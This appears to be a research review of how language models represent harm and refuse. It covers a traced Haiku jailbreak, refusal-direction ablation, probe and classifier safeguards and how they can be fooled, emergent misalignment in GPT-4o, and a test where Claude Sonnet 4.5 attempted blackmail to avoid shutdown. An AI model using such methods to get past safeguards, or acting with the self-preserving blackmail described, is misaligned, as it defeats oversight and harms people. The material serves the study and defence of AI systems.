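The cause of the refusal remains unclear. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was more active on the ordinary question about detection, which Haiku answered, so it can't explain the refusal by itself. Most of the other inputs to those harmful-request features were error nodes. The researchers speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text to support this.

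Haiku can evidently refuse without first activating the "make a bomb" features, so their weakness in the successful jailbreak can't fully explain why Haiku didn't refuse. It explains why the usual route to refusal was inactive, but not why the phrase of unrelated words also failed to trigger whatever route the separate letters did.

The April results also raise doubts about feature labels, because the published text examples made some features look more specific to making bombs than they were. One feature in the bomb group was also active on usernames, computer code and a bomb emoji. A harmful-request feature was about as active on a question about the contents of a notorious manual (78.2% of its highest activation in the published examples) as on the direct question about making a bomb (78.8%). Anthropic had based its own labels on more varied internal examples, which readers could not check.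 Anthropic asks readers to treat the update as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Why Haiku continued

After Haiku wrote "To make a bomb" and a comma, the two "make a bomb" features from the direct request were active at roughly 80% of baseline. Harmful-request and refusal features also appeared in the graph. Haiku had most of the internal signal that preceded its refusal of the direct request, yet the probability that it would immediately begin a refusal with "I" was only about 5%.

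Haiku had another opportunity to refuse after the next word, the verb that introduces the ingredients. At that point, it had a 56% probability of naming a particular substance. In about 30% of completions, it mentioned only unspecified chemicals or explosives and added that it would not give instructions. The team examined the plausible next tokens at each position and found that once Haiku had named the first ingredient, it was more than 99% likely to keep listing ingredients until the end of the sentence or clause.

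Lindsey and colleagues attribute the delayed refusal to grammar and self-consistency. A model trained to predict text learns that an unfinished list usually has another item. In their account, refusal features were already promoting an end to the sentence so that a refusal could start, but stopping there would have been ungrammatical, so the model was more likely to finish the sentence than interrupt it.

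Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, describes a conflict between grammatical coherence and safety, and says Haiku managed to refuse only after completing a grammatical sentence. That is true of the printed reply, but in the 30% of completions with unspecified chemicals, Haiku refused mid-sentence, which can be done grammatically.

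The evidence that grammar had an effect at this stage is also less direct than the evidence about the "make a bomb" feature. It consists largely of the probabilities of different continuations. Another ingredient was almost certain to come next, but that could reflect the sentence's topic as much as its grammar. The team does not report suppressing the grammar features while Haiku was listing ingredients to see whether it refused sooner.

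A small change to the prompt gives a further reason for doubt. When the team replaced one of the four words with another that started with the same letter, Haiku became highly likely to refuse after writing "To make a bomb,", even though the grammar at that point was the same. Grammar may have made a refusal less likely in both cases, but some difference between the two phrases decided the outcome, and the team does not identify it.

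The April study has better evidence for the effect of earlier words, although there the effect works in the opposite direction. When Haiku refused the harmless question about detecting a bomb, it had already written the beginning of a refusal, and the next words had to name what it was refusing. According to the graph, it combined the subject of bombs with a tendency to name something harmful, and so wrote that the user was asking how to create explosives.

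The researchers tested this by changing features at that point. When they strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original activation, and Haiku instead refused to help with identifying or detecting particular people or groups. When they suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, Haiku completed the sentence with "bomb detection", which correctly described the request but isn't something it normally refuses. Anthropic concludes that coherence can keep a model either complying or refusing, depending on how the reply started.

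### The refusal at the next sentence

After listing the ingredients, Haiku ended the sentence and wrote "However". In the graph for that word, features for harmful requests combine with "new sentence" features, which are active at full stops and similar places. The harmful-request features receive input from "make a bomb" features that are active on Haiku's own words. The danger had become explicit in the reply, and the new sentence gave Haiku a chance to change course.

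Some refusal features worked against "However". They promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I" instead, so two ways of refusing were competing. The team set the "new sentence" features to zero to find out what they contributed, and got opposite results depending on how they treated attention:

| "New sentence" features | Attention patterns | Most probable next word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
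| Unchanged | Normal | "However" (59%) | Refusal |
| Set to zero | Frozen | "I" (81%) | Direct refusal |
| Set to zero | Free to change | "then" (98%) | More instructions |

When the attention patterns were frozen at their original values, removing the "new sentence" features changed only the style of the refusal. The probability of "However" fell to 7%, and "I", which the refusal features promoted, became the more likely opening.

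When attention could respond to the change, the refusal disappeared. This suggests that the "new sentence" features help determine what information Haiku uses at that position, including information it needs to refuse. Haiku still had that information when attention was frozen. The graphs assume frozen attention, so they correctly represented the choice between "However" and "I" but missed the mechanism that made either refusal possible.

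The test with free attention is better evidence of what Haiku would do without these features, because attention in the real model depends on them. But the word "then" suggests that removing the features may have made Haiku treat the old sentence as unfinished, since it continued the instructions almost as if the full stop were not there. If so, the result confirms that the sentence boundary mattered but doesn't show how a boundary allows a refusal.

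The team also asked Haiku to leave out punctuation. If starting a new sentence helps Haiku refuse, removing sentence boundaries should delay the refusal. They found that this could make the jailbreak somewhat more effective, and in the printed reply, Haiku continued past the point where it had previously stopped. They give no success rates. The extra instruction also changed the prompt's wording, and replacing a single word could greatly change the probability of refusal, so one exchange is weak evidence that the lack of punctuation was responsible.

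### Later work on the missing attention step

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns through features and add the results to attribution graphs. An attention head computes a score from the vectors at two positions to determine how much one position takes from the other. If those vectors are sums of features, the score is largely a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from each position, and each pair can raise or lower the score.

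In November 2025, Anthropic reported using this kind of analysis to study how a user's stated intent to do harm affects Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two answer choices each, and paired each question with a statement that the user intended to do something harmful. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the statement was included, about what guessing would produce.

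Haiku still had a usable signal for the correct answer, since a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But in the attention heads that normally retrieve the right option, harm-detection features active on the answer text interacted with a refusal feature at the position where Haiku was choosing, which lowered the correct answer's score.

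Suppose, with invented numbers, that these heads normally give a correct answer a score of 3 and a wrong one a score of 1. If the interaction between harm and refusal subtracts 2.5 from the correct answer's score and nothing from the wrong one's, the scores become 0.5 and 1. The heads then retrieve the wrong answer, even though the feature marking the correct one is still active.

The refusal feature is usually active when Haiku declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. When the researchers suppressed it, accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably raise accuracy, but increasing it on the wrong answer restored accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that Haiku may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, while the refusal feature is easier to disable at a single point.

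This experiment shows that harm and refusal features can change what Haiku retrieves from earlier text, an effect that the original jailbreak graphs could not represent. This makes the attention explanation for the jailbreak more plausible, although the experiment did not involve a jailbreak and Haiku gave wrong answers instead of openly refusing. To test the explanation, researchers would need to apply the same analysis at the point where Haiku failed to connect "make one" with the weapon, and again at the start of the sentence in which it refused.

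### How far the explanation generalises

Lindsey and colleagues present the jailbreak as a single case and expect other jailbreaks to use different mechanisms. For example, a prompt that presents a harmful request as fiction may name the subject from the start. Haiku would then have no word to decode, so delayed recognition could not explain why it complied.

There is good evidence that Haiku was slow to recognize the harmful request in this prompt. Its harm-related features were weak when it wrote "BOMB" and much stronger after it restated the request, and activating a "make a bomb" feature early could bring the refusal forward. Grammar plausibly played a role too, but its effect is harder to separate from other influences, especially since Haiku refused at the same grammatical point after a small change to the phrase.

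A natural next step would be to trace many close variants of the prompt, including ones that Haiku refuses, and see which internal differences predict its reply. *ADAG* did something similar for a medical jailbreak on the open model Llama 3.1 8B and found one group of features whose influence increased with refusals and another whose influence increased with compliance. For Haiku, the time needed for analysis was an obstacle. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

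The instruction not to reason step by step may also have helped the jailbreak work. If a model first wrote out the decoded word and restated the request in its reasoning, both would be in its input before it began the answer. On Lindsey and colleagues' account, that should make an early refusal more likely. They do not report the simple test of running the same prompt without the instruction.

Some later evidence suggests that a model can represent an objection while producing text that conflicts with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, introduces a method that translates a model's activations into words they tend to make it produce, immediately or later. After fine-tuning, safety concerns appeared in these readings while the model was still processing the user's message. When the researchers supplied the beginning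 of a reply that went against the model's preferences, the readings included the word "BUT".

Haiku wrote the opening words itself in the jailbreak, whereas here they were supplied, but in both cases the model has to continue a reply that conflicts with its training. The study also found that when the researchers suppressed the representations that the method reads, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. That fits the idea that fairly automatic processes can continue a sentence while other parts of the model detect a problem, but it does not show that this happened in Haiku.

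## Harm signals published from GPT-4o, Gemini and later Claude models

Templeton et al. and Lindsey et al. wanted to explain what happens inside a model. Much of what developers have since published about harm signals is about the more practical problem of catching dangerous requests with little compute. Developers usually read a model's activations while it works and stop the reply if a harm score gets too high. The user sees a refusal, but a separate safeguard made the decision. Anthropic counts these blocked replies in its refusal rates, so those rates don't measure how often the model itself declines.

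| Developer | Model | Signal | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features active on questions about biological weapons | Trained classifiers |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 9B (open weights) | Harmful intent | Compared SAE features with a linear probe |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Trained a probe and built it into a safeguard |
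| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Trained probes, which informed a safeguard in Gemini |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | A "toxic persona" feature | Steered the model with it |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Words that the activations favour | Read them, and in one experiment removed some |

### Classifying questions about biological weapons

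*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAE features detect harmful prompts better than raw activations do. The team trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons, using the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of an 18-layer research model. The SAE for Sonnet had a million features, and the team had added biology text to the SAE's training data.

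Classifiers based on features performed about as well as those based on Sonnet's raw activations. The feature-based classifiers did slightly better on synthetic prompts when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Those based on raw activations did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human".

The features had a clearer advantage over raw activations on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Bricken and colleagues do not say which of the two models produced these figures, and they describe all their results as preliminary.

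The features also worked better when the classifier's examples included the human and assistant turn markers used in the model's own training data. The team recommends using the same format for the text that trains the model, the SAE and the classifier. The original Sonnet dictionaries were trained without conversations, so they did not meet this condition.

The team trained a classifier only on the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as the other classifiers. They did not investigate why, but suggest that shrinkage leaves a little of each feature in the reconstruction error. If so, even an experiment that clamps every harm feature to zero leaves behind enough information to recognise a harmful prompt.

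Features let researchers look at what a classifier has learned. One feature counted strongly towards "harmless" although it was active on formatting instructions unrelated to biology. Those instructions happened to appear mostly in the harmless training prompts, so a classifier could do well in tests partly by detecting them instead of harm. The team used this flaw to alter 300 harmful prompts, and both the classifier trained on features and the one trained on raw activations then labelled nearly all of them harmless. The raw-activation classifier had therefore learned the same false cue, but the researchers found it by looking at the features.

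### Sparse features against a plain probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a less favourable result for SAEs in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, rather than to a commercial Gemini model.

They labelled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, even if a jailbreak made the model comply. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and ran the main test on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

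A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 had an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely than a dense probe to pick up accidental patterns.

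The researchers suspected that the SAEs had seen too few real conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On familiar kinds of prompt, it scored almost as well as a probe trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar kinds, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The SAE was therefore discarding some information about harm that helps with unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

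Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. The dictionary may be missing some of the relevant concepts or may represent them badly. Or the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no single feature for it, and the probe would be adding up evidence from many concepts. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, but the probe should not have worked so well on new data if the labels were very arbitrary.

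The SAEs did help the team clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team corrected this before the comparison, which probably also helped the linear probe. Even so, these results and similar ones from other groups led the team to deprioritize SAE research.

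The disagreement with Anthropic's result is smaller than it looks, because both teams found plain probes to be strong and they tested different topics. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about harmful intent at the marker that closes the user's message, so a probe can find it in one place. Evidence about dangerous biology may be spread through a prompt, which would favour a classifier that uses the highest value of each feature.

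### What a probe's success shows

If a linear probe works on new prompts, some weighted sum of the model's activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing on new prompts is essential because a token's vector has thousands of numbers, so a classifier can often separate its training examples by accident. The result on Gemma is strong evidence that information about harmful intent is present in the activations and easy to read.

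It doesn't show that later layers read the same weighted sum. Suppose that at some layer a model stores two numbers, and that the layers after it decide whether to refuse by looking only at the second:

| Request | First number | Second number | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | Answer |
| Harmful, with a successful jailbreak | 1 | 0 | Answer |

A probe that reads the first number classifies all three requests correctly. But setting that number to zero at this layer changes none of the replies.

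The labels in the Gemma experiment give this worry some basis. If the probe is nearly perfect on prompts that include jailbreaks, it probably detects many harmful requests that the model answers. In those cases, the information the probe reads was not enough to produce a refusal. That information may still contribute to refusals on other prompts, but only an intervention like the ones on Haiku could show that.

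Training a probe to predict refusals instead of harm would not solve the problem, because the probe might detect a consequence of the decision to refuse, such as preparation for an apology.

### The probe that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's earlier safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and replies. It increased the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses less compute and reads the protected model's own activations.

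A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. The team gives the example of a probe on all the layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B, which would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with four billion weights takes about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

They trained their own probe on Claude Sonnet 4. At each token t, it computes a score

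zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is one long vector containing the activations from every layer, and W and b are learned. A positive score means that harm is more likely than not. During training, the team averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd token does not trigger the probe.

The labels cause a harder problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless words and only one of them become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on those shared words, even though they are harmless. The team avoids this by giving more weight to positions with high scores:

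loss = Σₜ wₜ × errorₜ

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score, and the sum in the lower formula runs over every position in the exchange. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label.

Suppose an exchange has two positions, a harmless opening with a score of −2 and a weight of 0.7%, and a later passage with a score of 3 and a weight of 99.3%. If the exchange is labelled harmful, the loss is only 0.06, compared with 1.09 if both positions had equal weight, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is labelled harmless, the loss is 3.03, because the later passage's high score is a false alarm.

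The labels came from another classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had fine-tuned to recognise content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe therefore learned to predict how that classifier would label an exchange, and its training included no information about whether Claude would refuse.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information about these weapons. They set each detector's threshold to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

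Probes that read fewer layers did worse, so useful evidence of harm seems to be spread over much of Sonnet 4's depth, and a dictionary trained on one middle layer would capture only part of it. The result does not show which layers matter for a refusal.

The probe and the separate classifiers also tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than alone. The team chose each detector's weight using the same data they reported results on, which makes the combination look a little better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

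In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange. When its score is high enough, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team ran this system alongside real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the original safeguard's rate of 0.38%. Most of that improvement did not come from the probe, since their rebuilt version of the original safeguard flagged 0.073%, and an intermediate version with two separate classifiers and no probe flagged 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced computation. The intermediate version used 27.8% as much computation as the original safeguard, and the version with the probe used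 3.5%.

People paid to attack the final system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and no single method obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions. One vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison with the other versions. The same number of attempts would be expected to find 1.7 at the intermediate version's rate and 3.7 at the old system's rate.

### Probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini

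In a similar Google DeepMind study, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes monitor only the user's prompts, while Anthropic's probe also monitors the model's reply.

Harmful cybersecurity requests are hard for a detector to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The test data therefore included ordinary coding prompts and harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a question about how a well-known breach happened.

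Simple probes did worst on long prompts. A basic linear probe averages its score over all the tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, and the probe misses the harmful ones. The basic probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

Using the single highest score instead can cause the opposite error, because a probe has many chances to make a mistake in a prompt with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. One such probe flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. The design the team selected for further tests calculates weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

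The team compared its probes with Gemini models that it had instructed to classify each prompt:

| Detector | Overall error | Short attacks missed | Attacks rewritten to evade detection, missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.58% | 20.65% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 16.01% | 33.87% | 0.2% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 8.58% | 42.46% | 0.7% |
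| Basic linear probe | 6.18% | 13.69% | 47.56% | 1.05% |

The overall error is a weighted average that counts flagging an ordinary prompt ten times as much as missing an attack. This is reasonable for a product whose users are mostly harmless, but it makes the detectors look more reliable against attackers than they are. Kramár and colleagues also write that one variant of their probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results its overall error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

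The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, by the team's estimate. When the team also ran Flash on the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain, the error was lower than for either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini.

The selected probe gives weaker evidence about how Gemini represents harm than a linear probe would. It passes each activation through its own small neural network before scoring it, so it can combine pieces of information that Gemini may never combine. The basic linear probe still caught about 86% of the short attacks, which suggests that much of the information is available in a simple form. None of these figures measures how often Gemini would have refused the prompts.

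### A persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI's main contribution is about harmful replies to mostly harmless questions. If developers fine-tune GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, it also gives malicious answers on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When a user asked one such model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

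Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a 2.1-million-feature SAE trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured which features became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, chose 1,000 candidates, and steered the original model with each. The feature with the strongest effect was active on pretraining text in which morally questionable characters spoke abusively, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

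Adding the feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. The team kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The effect was fairly specific, since GPT-4o recommended more illegal actions but did not give more factually incorrect answers.

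The same feature activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. This suggests that a model might comply with such a prompt because it has taken on a character who would, even if it recognises the harm. To test this, researchers would have to suppress the feature on those prompts and see whether GPT-4o refuses.

Emergent misalignment also seems to involve more than the loss of refusals. The team repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. That version scored only 7% for misalignment before the fine-tuning, mainly because of a few narrow problems, and became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. The score counts malicious, illegal and unethical content, so it does not show the toxic persona feature's effect on how often GPT-4o refuses harmful requests.

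### Unspoken words in later Claude models

For newer Claude models, Anthropic has published readings from the method that translates activations into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers estimate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final layer's vector, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

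J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by the matrix J estimates the activation's contribution to the final vector. The researchers then use the result to rank every word in the model's vocabulary, as the model does when it chooses its next token. Because J is an average over many contexts, the ranking shows which words the activation generally makes more likely, not only what the model will write next.

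The researchers compared a model with its earlier, pretrained version and found that safety concerns enter these readings after fine-tuning. The Haiku study lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison. The result fits the hypothesis that fine-tuning builds the assistant's response to harmful requests, but does not test it directly, because the method does not trace connections between features. A base model might also represent a request as harmful in a form that does not favour any particular word.

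One experiment provides causal evidence about a harmful action. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job managing a company's email. Sonnet learned from the emails that an executive who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. As it processed them, the readings included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. The share of runs in which Sonnet said it recognised a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before the change. Recognising the test had therefore helped prevent blackmail, but in most of the other runs Sonnet still declined on ethical grounds. No user had asked for anything harmful, so the experiment is not evidence of what happens inside Sonnet 4.5 when it refuses a request.

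In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model received false search results about Anthropic and left them out of its answer. The readings on those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The researchers conclude that Opus recognised an attempt to manipulate it and omitted the results for that reason. Their claim that Opus recognised the attempt is convincing, but the readings alone don't establish why it omitted the results.

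According to the study, the method reads only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass these representations. If refusing is largely automatic in a well-trained model, the method could miss some of the computation behind it for the same reason.

### What developers disclose about newer models

The probe-based safeguard protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest model in the six audit cases is Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, also lists alignment tests that use interpretability methods. These tests check for problems such as deception and awareness of being tested, rather than examining how refusals arise.

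Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, describes classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). When they detect one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and Anthropic tells the user. It is unclear from this description whether the classifiers read Fable's activations or only text.

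*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises the launch post for omitting another category of safeguards, related to developing frontier language models, which appears only in Fable's system card.

OpenAI has described a two-stage safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology, followed by a more computationally intensive check. The classifier detects a topic and does not by itself judge whether a request is harmful, so its decisions would reveal little about how an OpenAI model represents harm.

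Developers give few reasons for what they leave out, beyond the general appeal to safety and competition in the Sonnet study. Once Bricken and colleagues knew which features their classifier relied on, they could fool it with almost every prompt they altered, while a comparison attack based on raw activations mostly failed. Publishing the details of a working probe could help attackers in the same way, which is a more specific reason to leave them out.

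Kramár and colleagues partly got around this by also testing their designs on public datasets. Outsiders can use those results to check whether the method works, but they must rely on Google's account of how well it works in Gemini.

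## The single refusal direction in open models, and its revisions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a chat model's refusals depend on one direction in its residual stream, and much of the outside research on refusal in open models responds to this claim. They found such a direction in each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models' developers had used two different kinds of safety training, so the result doesn't seem to depend on which kind they used.

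### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the chat-format tokens that follow the instruction, then subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean of x on harmful instructions − mean of x on harmless instructions

This vector is the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives a different vector, so the team tested them all on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least.

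Directional ablation removes the component along this direction from the model's activations. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the average activation is (4, 3) on harmful instructions and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activation x = (5, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 along r̂. Subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along r̂.

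The same operation moves both averages to (1.12, −0.84). They always end up at the same point because r is the whole difference between them. Individual requests can still differ in other directions, and a real residual stream has thousands of them.

The team ablated the refusal direction, r, at every layer and token so that no layer could reintroduce it. This is more thorough than clamping a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature to zero, which can leave part of a concept behind.

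For the opposite test, they added r to the residual stream at every token, but only at the layer it came from. In the example, this moves the harmless average from (1, −1) to the harmful average, (4, 3).

### What "necessary and sufficient" means

The team tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. With r ablated, they refused much less often and gave unsafe answers. When the team added r on 100 harmless instructions, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

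The researchers scored replies to harmful instructions both by searching for stock refusal phrases and by having another model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each reply was harmful. The phrase search alone would count nonsense from a broken model as compliance, and the harm judgment guards against that mistake.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They call it necessary because the models largely stop refusing harmful requests when they cannot represent r, and sufficient because adding r makes a model refuse harmless requests. Both claims are about interventions on a working model, where adding r produces a refusal only because the later layers can turn it into one. Neither test rules out the possibility that other directions would also pass it.

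Some evidence suggests that r also matters when nobody edits the activations. The team studied a text suffix that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests. The suffix reduced the activations' similarity to r to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that normally wrote most to r also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. These results fit the claim well, but they cover only one suffix and one model.

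Arditi and colleagues call their paper more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction. They warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also don't know what the direction represents, and suggest it could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They searched for directions by their effects instead of subtracting averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to stop refusals without changing replies to harmless requests.

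The new directions had fewer side effects than the difference between averages. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen 2.5 14B normally scored 70.8. Ablating the difference between averages lowered the score to 63.3, and ablating the new direction lowered it to 67.9. The original method therefore seems to pick up something besides refusal.

The team then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

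r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither number is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which would strengthen one part of the refusal signal and weaken the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. More of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. A plausible reason is that large models have more room for separate directions. The residual stream of Qwen 2.5 has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-weight version and 1,536 in the smallest.

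A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that many similar vectors happen to disturb, even if the vectors are perpendicular. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but the next layers are non-linear and can pass the effect on. The team found a direction perpendicular to the difference between averages, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

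They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

The requirement is that ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. The team still found several directions that met it and controlled refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several directions together had a stronger effect than ablating one, and ablating four together had a stronger effect than ablating the original difference between averages.

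These findings are consistent with the original experiments. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two independent signals exceeds 3, and a harmful request gives each signal a value of 2. The total is 4, so the model refuses. Ablating either signal lowers the total to 2, so each is necessary. Adding 4 units of either signal to a harmless request causes a refusal, so each is sufficient. Arditi and colleagues could have found one of two such signals and reported its effects correctly, but been wrong to call it the only one.

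The model in this example still makes its decision from one total, as Haiku might despite its clustered refusal features. Representational independence can't rule this out, because two directions can leave each other unchanged and still feed the same later step. The searches may also have favoured similar mechanisms, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference between averages to generate the example replies that guided every search. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have limited what they found.

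### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and by refusal at the end of the whole input. The original refusal direction comes from the tokens after the instruction, so their result suggests that the direction represents refusal more than harm.

Those closing tokens also affect how often models refuse. The team left them out and measured the refusal rate on harmful instructions:

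| Model | Refusals with the closing tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, again by subtracting averages. Adding this direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

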